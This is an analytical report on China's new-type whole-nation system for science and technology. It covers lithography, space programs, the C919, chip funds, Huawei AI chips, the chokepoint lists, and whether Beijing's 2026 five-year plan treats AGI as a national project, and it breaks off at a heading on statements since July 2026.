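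Huawei coordinates the DUV work too. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei invests in lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into factories, including SMIC's. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, called this a project management role and said someone had to play it because a prototype is useless until thousands of suppliers and customers act together. A chipmaker that tries an unproven machine risks ruining its own output, so it needs a push or a promise from someone with money. The leading Chinese machine still uses lenses from Zeiss, a German company that says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

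The EUV project also became slightly less secret. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists in September that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source and said 90 percent of its components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimated that the light source was three to five years from mass production. It produces 15 watts, compared with roughly 250 or more in ASML's production machines.

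Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, thought such announcements had a lot to do with money, because state-backed projects have to show results and a prototype attracts more funding. His point applies more to Langdao Silex's display than to the Shenzhen machine, which its builders tried to hide.

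### Where coordination fails

In July 2026 Xi told scientists that China's spending on science was not effective enough and that blockages remained in its institutions, according to his speech in 湖北日报 (2026). Some blockages come from the division of authority that the commission was supposed to end. The planning agency apparently still approves large research facilities. The industry ministry took over the high-technology zones from the science ministry in 2023. Separate bodies under the Party and the military handle weapons research and technology that has both civilian and military uses. Advanced chips could fall under any of them.

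Local governments also have their own priorities. IGCC and MERICS's *(Re)Centralization* (2024) found that their efforts often departed from national needs and that the more developed regions took too little part. After four decades of local autonomy, cities tend to look for projects that will bring them companies and jobs. Shenzhen's case is easier because the national priority is also a local one. The city's research program for 2026, 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度深圳市重点产业研发计划*, supports work on EUV light sources. But an institute in Shanghai, a start-up there and researchers at Tsinghua University have also been working on EUV light. Nobody outside the system can tell whether this is a deliberate race between different methods or simple duplication, because the government has not published a plan or a budget for the work.

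Staffing is a less certain weakness. Before the 2023 reform, the science ministry had 364 official posts, or more than 1,000 people including its affiliated bodies. Cheung considers this large for a Party commission's office and expects the ministry to cope, although he calls its double role a herculean challenge. The ministry may be shorter of expertise than of staff. Cheung writes that many scientists resent it because officials with limited scientific knowledge control research money. Officials who can't judge a technical claim have to rely on the people making it, who have an interest in getting more funding.

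Secrecy makes all of this worse. The commission has not disclosed the subjects or members of its working groups, and the government has not published its science plan for 2021 to 2035. When Goodrich looked in 2024, he found almost no public reference linking the commission to semiconductors or AI, though he was nearly certain that it dealt with both. The secrecy keeps information from Washington, but also from Chinese companies that might already have part of the solution to another group's problem. The bomb program had the same difficulty until its engineers began explaining their problems to the research institutes.

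## What the system has delivered in chips, aircraft and space

The Party keeps its science commission's work secret, but outsiders can check some of the results by counting the airliners in service or taking chips apart. Officials credit the new-type whole-nation system with the Chang'e moon missions, the BeiDou navigation satellites and the C919 airliner. Chips are a harder test, because foreign control of them is a major reason the leadership wanted the system.

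### Moon missions and BeiDou

The government approved the lunar program in 2004, and all six numbered missions through 2024 reached their main goals. Chang'e-4 landed on the far side of the moon in January 2019, and Chang'e-5 brought back about 1.7 kilograms of rock and soil in December 2020. Chang'e-6 returned in June 2024 with about 1.9 kilograms from the far side, the first samples any country had brought back from there.

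BeiDou took longer. China began it in 1994 so that its armed forces would not depend on the American GPS. It launched the first two satellites in 2000, covered the Asia-Pacific region by 2012 and completed the global network in 2020. The transport ministry also created the first users when, in 2013, it began requiring new long-distance buses and trucks with dangerous cargo in nine provinces to carry BeiDou receivers.

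Both programs had a lot in common with the bomb program. The state was the main customer, failures were obvious, and a small number of working units was enough (BeiDou needs about 30 satellites). The main contractor, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, descends from the missile academy that Qian Xuesen helped found in 1956. China's record in space may therefore owe more to that organization's six decades of experience than to a doctrine the leadership adopted in 2019.

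China is weaker in the parts of the space business that depend on volume and cost. In *Evaluation of Breakthrough Development Effectiveness in Ten Key Areas of China's Manufacturing*, a Chinese Academy of Engineering review, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) put space equipment in the second of four grades. They found that China's rockets lag in lifting power and reusability, and its communications satellites in number and quality. The American company SpaceX first landed a booster from an orbital launch in 2015. Two Chinese landing attempts in December 2025, one with a private rocket and one with a state-built rocket, both ended with the loss of the booster.

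### The C919 airliner

The C919 airliner was one of the 16 megaprojects in the 2006 science plan. In 2008, the government founded a state company, Comac, to build it. The aircraft first flew in 2017, three years late, and began carrying passengers in May 2023.

In 2025, Comac delivered about 15 C919s after planning for 75. That brought total deliveries to a little over 30, all to China's three big state-owned airlines. Airbus delivers about 600 jets a year from its competing A320 family. Europe's aviation regulator has not certified the C919, and in 2025 its head expected the process to take another three to six years.

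The engines come from CFM International, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. Honeywell supplies the auxiliary power unit, wheels and brakes, Collins Aerospace supplies the communication and navigation equipment, and Germany's Liebherr supplies the landing gear. In late May 2025 the US government suspended exports of engine technology to Comac, then allowed them again in July. China is developing its own engine, the CJ-1000A, but it had not completed certification by May 2025, according to *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies* (Zhang, 2025), a translated survey of the chokepoint list.

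The C919 is a success by the standard that the Y-10 failed, because airlines fly it, but the state owns those airlines and also paid for the aircraft. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2020 that Comac had received $49 billion to $72 billion in state support. Comac can now design an airliner and assemble it from other companies' systems, which only a few companies in the world can do. The chokepoint remains, however, because a foreign government can still stop production by withholding the engines.

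### The national chip fund

The main tool for chips is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The total is about 687 billion yuan, or $96 billion. Nineteen state-owned investors funded the third phase, according to business registration records reviewed by Caixin Global (2024). The finance ministry has the largest stake, 17 percent.

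The Big Fund buys shares in companies instead of giving them grants. One of its investments was in a Beijing subsidiary of SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. In June 2026 SMIC bought the 49 percent of the subsidiary it didn't already own, paying the other shareholders with 40.6 billion yuan of new SMIC shares. This made the fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). So the state paid for a factory years before it was worth much and now holds listed shares that it can keep or sell. Other state investors are copying the method. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng 2026) reported that the insurer China Life was setting up a $737 million chip fund.

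Equity investment also gives fund managers wide discretion over other people's money. In July 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency announced it was investigating Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's president. It also investigated several current and former executives of the company that manages the fund's investments. Investigators took away Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a university-owned chip group that had gone bankrupt the year before. In May 2025 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for corruption. eeNews Europe reports that critics called the fund's early investments a "scattergun" approach, open to waste and fraud.

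Local governments made worse mistakes. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) started in 2017 with a promise to invest 128 billion yuan in a plant for chips more advanced than any Chinese company could then make. It hired a former research chief of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in chipmaking. It also bought an ASML lithography machine, but soon pledged it to a bank for a loan of about 580 million yuan. HSMC's majority owner was a private company with no experience of chips that reportedly never paid in its share of the capital. HSMC never sold a chip, and a Wuhan district government that had put in public money took it over in November 2020 and dismissed the staff a few months later. There were similar cases, and in October 2020 the national planning agency complained publicly about chip ventures with no experience, no technology and no talent.

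The district officials had no early test like the uranium measurements at Lanzhou. A chip plant takes years to build, and until it produces something, its backers can judge it only by its staff, equipment and the promises made about it.

The fund's money also produced real companies. Tsinghua Unigroup, the group that Zhao ran into bankruptcy, created the memory-chip maker YMTC. By 2022 YMTC's flash memory was good enough that Apple considered using it in iPhones, but American politicians objected. According to Wang and colleagues, Chinese factories made 451 billion chips in 2024, up from 109 billion in 2015. Most are older types used in cars and appliances. The official 2015 roadmap called for China to supply 70 percent of its own chips by 2025, but the country missed that target by a wide margin.

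### Chinese AI chips

Huawei makes the leading Chinese AI chips, called Ascend. Cambricon, Moore Threads and several other companies sell competing chips. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main model in 2025, can perform about 800 trillion calculations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about 990 trillion. The best chips in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which went on sale in late 2024, perform about 2,500 trillion.

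Huawei makes up for this by wiring more chips together. One of its systems joins 384 of its 910C chips to perform about 300,000 trillion calculations a second, compared with 180,000 trillion for an Nvidia system with 72 Blackwell chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system uses about four times as much electricity, so each calculation takes more than twice the energy. China has plenty of electricity and can tolerate the extra use, but the system also needs five times as many chips, which are in short supply in China.

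SMIC manufactures Ascend chips at roughly the 7-nanometer level. Without EUV machines, it has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40 percent of the 910C chips worked, twice the share of a year before. TechInsights took apart some 910C chips in 2025 and found silicon from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the silicon through an intermediary, despite American restrictions.

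Nobody outside Huawei knows how many AI chips it makes. A senior US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000, including chips assembled from TSMC silicon. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make around 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Nvidia sells several million AI chips a year, most of them faster than Huawei's.

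Huawei's chip for early 2026, the Ascend 950PR, has memory that the company says it developed itself. This matters because the United States restricted sales of advanced memory to China in December 2024. The chip performs about 1,000 trillion calculations a second at 8-bit precision, a fifth of what Nvidia's best Blackwell chips can do, and the gap in single-chip speed has grown. Software is also a problem, since most AI developers write for Nvidia's software. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, failed, and went back to Nvidia chips for the training.

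Despite export controls, China now makes hundreds of thousands of AI chips, up from almost none ten years ago. Whether that counts as success depends on the goal. The chips are useful for running trained models inside China, but they have not given Chinese companies as much compute as their foreign competitors have.

### The list of 35 chokepoints

Chinese officials and journalists often sum up the wider record with a 2018 list of 35 chokepoint technologies. The list comes from the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, which published an article on each technology and speculated about what would happen if foreigners cut off the supply. CSET's *35 key stranglehold technologies* translates a later summary by the education ministry. The entries range from lithography machines to the cutters that grind railway track. Some are not products, such as iCLIP (a laboratory method for studying RNA)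 and aviation safety standards.

According to Cheung, Chinese media organizations reviewed the list in 2023 and found that only 14 chokepoints remained. He doesn't describe their method. DiskMFR's *China's 35 Critical Technologies*, an article on a data-storage supplier's website, may give the same count, since it finds that China had overcome at least 21 of the 35. It assesses each item using public information, and some of that evidence is weak. For tactile sensors, which give robots a sense of touch, it cites two university announcements. For aircraft engine housings, it reports that the first housing for one Western engine had arrived at the port of Tianjin for assembly in China.

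The count had hardly changed two years later. Zhang first reports that China had broken foreign monopolies in 60 to 70 percent of the 35 areas, or 21 to 24 of them. But the article's conclusion says the same 60 to 70 percent had seen breakthroughs "or partial progress", which is a much weaker claim.

The items also differ in importance. Chen Jing, a commentator writing in the Chinese press in 2023, noted that about 20 of the 35 are single products that come mostly from countries such as Japan, Germany and Sweden, and that they had drawn almost no sanctions. He meant this as reassurance, but it also means that China could cross off more than half the list without mastering the technologies that Washington restricts, most of which involve chips.

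### The Academy's surveys

The Chinese Academy of Engineering, the state's top advisory body for engineers, has done more careful work. In 2019 it compared 26 industries with the world's best and found China behind in 15. According to Cheung, the gap was large in ten, including civilian aircraft, robots and new materials. It was widest in five: chips, operating systems and industrial software, information equipment for smart factories, aircraft engines, and farm machinery. (Cheung's English calls this last gap "significant", but the Chinese, 差距巨大, means huge.)

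CCAS's *CHINA-HI-TECH* reports that the Academy's president, Zhou Ji, gave a different set of results for 26 industries that October. Six were self-controllable, ten were "safe and controllable", two depended heavily on foreign supplies, and eight depended on them extremely heavily. He was measuring security of supply, while the comparison with the world's best measured technical level. An industry can lag technically and still have secure supplies if several countries sell what it needs.

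The 2023 update projected that many of the ten industries with large gaps would join the world's advanced ranks by 2030, but that the five with the widest gaps would still be behind. This forecast shouldn't count as evidence of progress so far.

The Academy's 2026 review covers the ten years of Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing launched in 2015. Twenty-six Academy members and more than 500 specialists graded 16 industries on market share, technology and security of supply, and held over 60 meetings to check the results.

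| Grade | Industries |
|---|---|
| Ahead of plan, world-leading | Communications equipment, ships, railway equipment, electric cars, power equipment |
| Completed, at an advanced level | Space equipment, fuel-efficient cars |
| Basically completed, behind the best | Chips and chipmaking equipment, machine tools, robots, aircraft, farm machinery, new materials, biomedicine, medical devices |
| Not completed, far behind | Operating systems and industrial software |

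The Academy was evaluating a strategy that it had itself proposed after a study in 2013 and 2014, according to *A Study on the Issues of Conducting China's Manufacturing Power Strategy*. The reviewers judged technology partly against roadmaps that the Academy had helped to write. "Basically completed" is a generous grade for chips, given the 70 percent target. The review also treats China's large share of the world's AI servers as the end of its dependence on foreign high-end servers, although most of the AI chips in such servers came from Nvidia. It later acknowledges that foreign companies dominate the market for those chips.

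But the Academy also had a reason to stress weaknesses, because its reviewers were recommending a national fund and five to ten years of concentrated effort for six industries that are still far behind. Their list is almost the same as the 15th Five-Year Plan's, with aircraft engines in place of biomanufacturing.

*The World China Made* (2024), a report from U.S. Senator Marco Rubio's office, came close to the Academy's result. It found that China could credibly claim to lead in four of the plan's ten sectors: electric vehicles, power generation, shipbuilding and high-speed rail. All four are in the Academy's top grade. Rubio wanted the United States to adopt its own industrial policy, so his staff had a motive to make China look strong. Still, the top of the ranking is fairly trustworthy because two groups with such different interests agree on where China leads. The middle of the ranking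 rests more on the Academy's judgment.

### What would have happened without the program

A scorecard can show that an industry improved but not why. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reports an Academy forecast that seven Chinese industries will still lead the world in 2030. Two of them, textiles and home appliances, became world leaders without a national campaign for core technologies.

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of state money by comparing companies that received it with similar ones that didn't. In *Picking Winners?* (2022), Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren found that among Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2018, subsidies tended to go to less productive ones, and recipients had slower productivity growth afterward. Branstetter and Li (2022) found that companies targeted by Made in China 2025 got more innovation subsidies, but found little statistical evidence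 that they became more productive, did more research, filed more patents or earned higher profits. ITIF, a Washington think tank, blames favoritism by local governments and lending that favors state-owned firms over more efficient private ones in *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025).

These results count against ordinary subsidies, but they don't settle whether the new-type system works. Officials may have been supporting weak companies to save jobs, in which case slow growth led to the subsidies, rather than the other way around. A subsidized company's accounts also leave out benefits to other companies. If a subsidized toolmaker keeps a chip plant running after an embargo, the gain appears in the chip plant's accounts. Most of the data also come from before 2019, when the leadership had not yet made the system a national doctrine.

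Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021) found a more encouraging result in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, a study of a tax rule. Companies whose research spending passed a fixed share of sales paid a much lower tax rate, and many reported spending just above that threshold. About a quarter of the research spending they reported was other expenses relabeled as research, but the rest was real. The study estimated that doubling a company's research would raise its productivity by 9 percent. This suggests that the state can buy useful research if it accepts that some of the money will be wasted.

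The policy clearly changed the outcome in shipbuilding. China's share of the world's new ship orders rose from 30 percent in 2015 to 74 percent in 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur (2019) modeled an earlier period, 2006 to 2013, to estimate what would have happened without subsidies. They found that the subsidies greatly increased China's market share but also drew in many inefficient shipyards, and that the gains to Chinese shipbuilders and their customers were small compared with the cost. Judged by market share alone, the policy will look like a success regardless of that cost. A government that wants shipyards for its navy may also consider the subsidies worthwhile.

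The electric car industry received more state money than the C919 program and faced far more competition. Kennedy estimated total support at about $230 billion from 2009 to 2023. For years the government paid most of this to any approved carmaker for each car it sold, so buyers decided which companies received it. Hundreds of companies entered, and many have since failed. In 2016 the finance ministry caught several companies claiming subsidies for vehicles that did not exist or did not qualify. Officials protected the industry for some years by denying subsidies to cars with South Korean batteries, but they also let Tesla build a factory in Shanghai, which forced Chinese carmakers to compete with the best foreign one. Annual sales of electric and plug-in hybrid cars grew from 330,000 in 2015 to almost 12.9 million in 2024, about 65 percent of the world total. Support per car fell from nearly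 $14,000 in 2018 to under $5,000 in 2023. The industry would probably have grown much later without the subsidies, and it might have resembled Comac, the C919's maker, if its companies had not had to compete.

In chips, the fund's effect is hard to separate from that of American sanctions. Until 2020, Huawei designed its best chips and had TSMC make them, and Chinese chipmakers struggled to win such customers even with the fund's backing. That year a new American rule stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei, which then had to turn to Chinese chipmakers. Chen Jing argues that the sanctions gave Chinese products the market they had most needed. That seems right, although SMIC could take Huawei's orders only because the state, through the fund, had been paying for its factories for years.

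### Which tasks suit the system

The difficulty usually lies in getting domestic components adopted, as ballpoint pens illustrate. China makes most of the world's ballpoint pens but imported the tiny steel balls in their tips. In 2011 the science ministry began a project to make the balls domestically, and a state-owned steelmaker succeeded after five years and 60 million yuan of state funding. China reportedly still imports 80 percent of the balls, according to The Asymmetric, a newsletter on industrial policy. The domestic balls did not work well with the pen makers' Swiss machines or their Japanese and German ink, and the quantities were too small to interest other steel mills. CSET found the same pattern in the 35 newspaper articles. Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, often bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and university breakthroughs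 often found no commercial use.

The system has therefore done best when the state itself uses the result, as with moon missions and BeiDou. It has also done well in industries such as electric cars and power equipment, where it could create a huge home market and let companies compete for it. It has done worst with products that must fit into technical systems other people built. Industrial software, the only field in the Academy's bottom grade, is an example. Engineers who have spent years with one design program, and whose suppliers use it too, will not switch just because a ministry has funded another. Aircraft engines and the most advanced chips pose a further difficulty because much of the skill comes from decades of making them in quantity.

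In *Case study and enlightenment of key and core technology research*, Han (2025) takes a related view from inside China's policy world, arguing that the right starting point for a national effort depends on how mature the technology is, what the demand is like and how commercial the product is. The article covers only successful cases, so it can't show whether failed efforts had the same features.

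AI chips fall between these cases. Beijing can find buyers for them, much as it did for BeiDou, and in 2025 it told large internet companies to stop ordering some of Nvidia's chips. But while a bus company loses nothing by using a slightly worse navigation receiver, an AI company that has to use slower chips falls behind foreign competitors that don't.

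## Whether Beijing treats AGI as a national project

Beijing can tell internet companies to buy Chinese AI chips without having any plan to build AGI. Accounts of Chinese policy often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- AI is a national priority.
- The leadership has applied the new-type whole-nation system to AI.
- The central government has a project to build AGI.

Official statements make clear that AI is a priority and that the new-type whole-nation system applies to it, but neither fact shows that an AGI project exists. A government might favor AI to make factories more productive, and it might mobilize engineers to make chips that companies then use as they like.

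A central AGI project comparable to the bomb program would have a stated goal, an organization accountable for reaching it by a set date, and researchers and compute reserved for the project.

### A priority among several

The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan aims to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. In January 2026 Xi told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which summarizes a *South China Morning Post* report. Three weeks later Premier Li Qiang led a State Council study session on AI and called for breakthroughs across the whole industry, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation,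 application* (2026).

AI shares this rank with quantum computing and biotechnology, which Xi put beside it in the January speech. Ten days later he chaired a Politburo session on "future industries", which CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) translates. The Party had named the main future industries in October 2025, and the list given by China Daily (2026) does not include AGI. It consists of quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) and 6G.

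### The 2025 Politburo session and the industry ministry

Xi's statement to the Politburo in April 2025 is the clearest evidence that the whole-nation system applies to AI. According to the opening paragraph of Xinhua's summary, he called for using the system, being self-reliant, and being "strongly oriented toward applications". He also wanted companies to lead the innovation system. He called for concentrated effort on chips and basic software, which AI developers need whether or not they are trying to build AGI.

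Study sessions are usually meant to settle and broadcast a view the leader already holds, according to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk. Most of each session, which lasts about two hours, is a lecture by an outside expert. Party staff work with the expert for months, with up to three rehearsals, to fit the lecture to the leader's priorities. Some sessions do lead to action. In 2021, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin.

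This time the ministry responded within six weeks. On 3 June 2025 its minister, Li Lecheng, held a meeting to carry out what he called Xi's "important instructions" on AI. *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* (Johnson, 2025) lists the resulting tasks, which include more computing power, better industrial datasets, faster use of large models in manufacturing, technical standards, tax incentives and tools to detect faked images and audio. Johnson concludes that the Party now treats AI as a strategic national project that companies must align with if they want state support.

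The meeting shows a ministry applying the doctrine to AI, but the tasks are those of an industry ministry that wants factories to use AI. None of them requires a model that can match people at most intellectual work, and the ministry could complete them all with existing models.

### AGI in official texts before 2026

The ambiguous term 通用人工智能 has appeared in national policy since at least 2017. That year's plan lists "data-driven" mathematical models and theory of 通用人工智能 among many research subjects, according to Johnson's October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation.

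In 2020 the city of Beijing, with support from the science and education ministries, set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence under Zhu Songchun, a computer vision specialist who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Its task was to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people, so "general artificial intelligence" here clearly meant AGI in the strong sense.

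Zhu made his comparison with Two Bombs, One Satellite in March 2023, as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets each spring alongside the legislature. He also wanted China to seize the "strategic high ground" of technology and industry. The conference's roughly 2,000 members submit thousands of proposals a year, and the government does not have to adopt any of them. Zhu also stood to benefit, since he ran an institute that would have been an obvious candidate for funding.

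The Politburo used the term itself the following month, in April 2023. According to the official account of a meeting on the economy, the leaders called for attention to developing 通用人工智能, creating a good environment for innovation and preventing risks. They gave the subject one sentence and did not compare it with the bomb. ChatGPT, released five months earlier, probably influenced them more than Zhu's proposal did.

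Local governments went further. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to promote 通用人工智能. Officials were to pool computing power from several cloud companies, open datasets for training, fund research on large models, and explore "new paths" to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Johnson calls the measures the first systematic policy below the national level to treat AGI as achievable. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan, and in April 2025 Shanghai invited teams to compete for work in five subfields, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

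Some of these efforts used the term loosely. In December 2023 the city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia hosted a "general AI" contest that drew more than 120 companies, and a national contest in Anhui attracted more than 300 teams. Both contests were about applying the technology, and Anhui offered subsidies to winners who set up in the province. Local officials seeking investment had good reason to use a fashionable term. These programs show that the term was popular with local governments, but not that Beijing had assigned those governments parts of a single project.

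In August 2025 the State Council issued its AI Plus policy, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its main targets are for adoption of new AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), which is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Johnson writes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but the term AGI is his own, and the passages he quotes are about agents and large models for science. China could meet both targets with assistants that fall well short of AGI, if enough people used them.

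### The 2026 plan in Chinese

The 15th Five-Year Plan matters more than these earlier texts because every ministry and province has to work from it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This is literally wrong, because the 2017 plan used the same Chinese term. The claim is more defensible if Trivium means that this is the first major national document to treat AGI as a goal rather than a research topic for mathematicians.

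Some press summaries suggested that the planners had promised "unconventional measures" for AI. Sinocism's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* prints the Chinese text that went before the legislature in March 2026, so readers can check this. The relevant phrases follow.

| Chinese phrase | Meaning | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 完善新型举国体制 | Improve the new-type whole-nation system | The whole of Chapter 8, on core technologies and original research |
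| 采取超常规措施 | Take unconventional measures | Chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials, biomanufacturing |
| 科技战略部署 | Strategic deployment of science and technology | AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, new energy |
| 超常规布局…学科专业 | Set up university subjects on an unconventional scale | Emerging fields such as AI and chips |
| 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Explore development paths for AGI | Chapter 12, on computing power, algorithms and data |
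| 论证建设超大规模智算集群 | Study the case for building ultra-large AI computing clusters | Chapter 12 |

The press summaries were therefore mistaken about AI research. The list of fields for "unconventional measures" ends with 等 ("and so on"), so an official could argue that it extends to AI, but that reading is strained because the planners dealt with AI separately in the next section. A related phrase does apply to AI in Chapter 11, but there it concerns new university courses.

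The sentence about the whole-nation system, however, appears in the introduction to Chapter 8, before both sections, so it covers AI as well as chips. The planners intend to use the system for AI research but reserve their strongest promise for the technologies that AI runs on. Xi had drawn the same distinction in April 2025.

AGI appears in Chapter 12, at the end of a sentence in which the planners encourage innovation in agents, embodied intelligence, models that handle images and sound as well as text, and groups of AI systems that work together. Sinocism translates the closing phrase as "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence". EUCLERA's translation, "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", sounds more determined, but the Chinese text that went to the legislature has no word for "actively".

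The planners probably used 通用人工智能 to mean something beyond current models, though the text doesn't define it. Chinese officials use the phrase loosely, and it might refer only to more versatile AI. But in the text's next sentence, the planners call for general large models (通用大模型) and specialized models for particular industries to develop together. They had an ordinary term for today's general-purpose models and used a different one for the technology whose path is still to be explored.

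The national planners call for "decisive breakthroughs" in chips but only for exploration of AGI. They name no organization to do the exploring and set no date by which it should succeed. The wording closely resembles the city of Beijing's 2023 measures, which also paired the search for paths to AGI with embodied intelligence. By 2026 the idea had moved from city policy to the national plan, which gave it more official standing, but it had not become much more specific.

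A box of frontier research projects uses a stronger verb in its entry on brain science, which ends with a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The rest of that entry is about how the brain works and how to treat its diseases, while the entry on AI covers chips, software, model design and safety. Chinese neuroscientists who think the brain is the best model for general intelligence can therefore apply for state money to build one. This is a commitment to research on one possible route to AGI, but as one project among others that include new drugs, fusion and polar exploration.

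Compute is the part of an AGI effort that would most need a serious national project. The planners promise only to study the case for ultra-large clusters. (Sinocism's machine translation has "conduct demonstration and construction", which wrongly suggests that building has been approved.) They also want companies to build and run computing centers on market terms, and cheaper computing for small firms. Planners who meant to concentrate the country's best chips on one AGI effort would have little reason to spread them among small firms.

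### The dispute over Beijing's intentions

Johnson makes the fullest case that Beijing is pursuing AGI. In his October 2025 article, he calls AGI a top-priority project and argues that frontier research and wide use of AI support each other. In his account, using AI in factories and public services brings growth and political support, while breakthroughs could eventually give the state an AGI it controls. If he is right, officials' interest in applications is not evidence against an interest in AGI.

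Researchers at CSET had reached a similar view from other evidence. *China's Advanced AI Research* (William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues, 2022) identified 30 Chinese institutions working on some aspect of general AI, including brain-inspired AI and links between brains and computers. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), also from CSET, reported that leading Chinese scientists doubted that large language models alone would lead to AGI. It also reported that the state was backing other approaches. On this view, an observer who looks only for a giant training cluster could miss China's pursuit of AGI. The brain science entry in the 2026 plan supports this view.

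The opposing view appears in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of specialists' comments from spring 2025. Kristy Loke thinks Beijing believes it can win its competition with the United States by adopting AI widely rather than racing toward an "elusive" AGI. As evidence, she points out that after ChatGPT the government worked on access to compute and data across the country rather than putting its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the official message had changed since 2018. The summary of Xi's remarks does not refer to AGI or superintelligence. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is an older specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition, which were not booming at the time.

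Johnson's side can reasonably reply that the summary's omission of AGI need not mean Beijing is indifferent to it. As Toner noted, the summary also omitted generative AI and large language models, which Beijing was plainly not ignoring. Regulators had been writing rules for them since 2023, and China Daily reported that Xi visited the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center, a hub for companies working on large models, in the same month as the session.

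The choice of lecturers is ambiguous too. The leadership has twice chosen experts who take AGI seriously, but their lectures may have been about other topics. The ChinaTalk contributor found that Zheng had said for years that the field's final challenge was to give machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on what they do. Gao Wen, who lectured at the 2018 session, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI.

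Loke also bases her interpretation partly on Xi's "Four Orientations", a 2020 list of what science should serve. She takes it to mean that economic value should guide research. But the world's scientific frontier comes first on the list and the economy second, so Johnson could also cite it to support his claim that Beijing wants both.

The best reply from Loke's side is that wanting AGI is different from organizing the country to get it. Much of Johnson's evidence depends on treating general-purpose models, agents and AGI as one thing. He reads the industry ministry's instruction to plan for "general large models" as a sign that AGI had entered the core of industrial strategy. He also writes that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions, although Xi never used the term. Under a definition this broad, almost any support for advanced AI would count as pursuit of AGI, even if the government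 didn't have AGI in mind. The CSET evidence is also limited, because thirty institutions following different theories look more like a research field than a national project.

The 2026 plan, which came almost a year after Loke and Toner wrote, weakens any claim that AGI is missing from national policy. Loke's main argument still largely holds, because she was describing where the government puts its resources, and the plan reserves none specifically for AGI.

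In the same DigiChina collection, Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute takes a middle position. She thinks policymakers tacitly support AGI as long as whatever gets that name is economically useful and has basic safeguards, whereas some foreigners assume that the Party would never allow an AI it could not control. Her view has held up well. It fits a plan that describes AGI as a path to explore, close to passages on industrial uses and risk management. It also fits Xi's description of AI risks as "unprecedented", the strongest language he had used about them.

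The ChinaTalk contributor was also between the two camps, writing that Xi "definitively did not signal any particular emphasis on AGI", but that Xi's call for national planning of compute was the kind of step that would probably accompany a push for general intelligence. However, national planning would also help even out the use of China's computing centers, whatever they are used for.

On balance, the texts support a weaker claim than Johnson's. Beijing regards AGI as a legitimate goal, pays for some research toward it and would like Chinese organizations to reach it. The public record does not show that Beijing has assigned the task to a responsible organization with a deadline, as it did for the bomb.

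### Statements since July 2026

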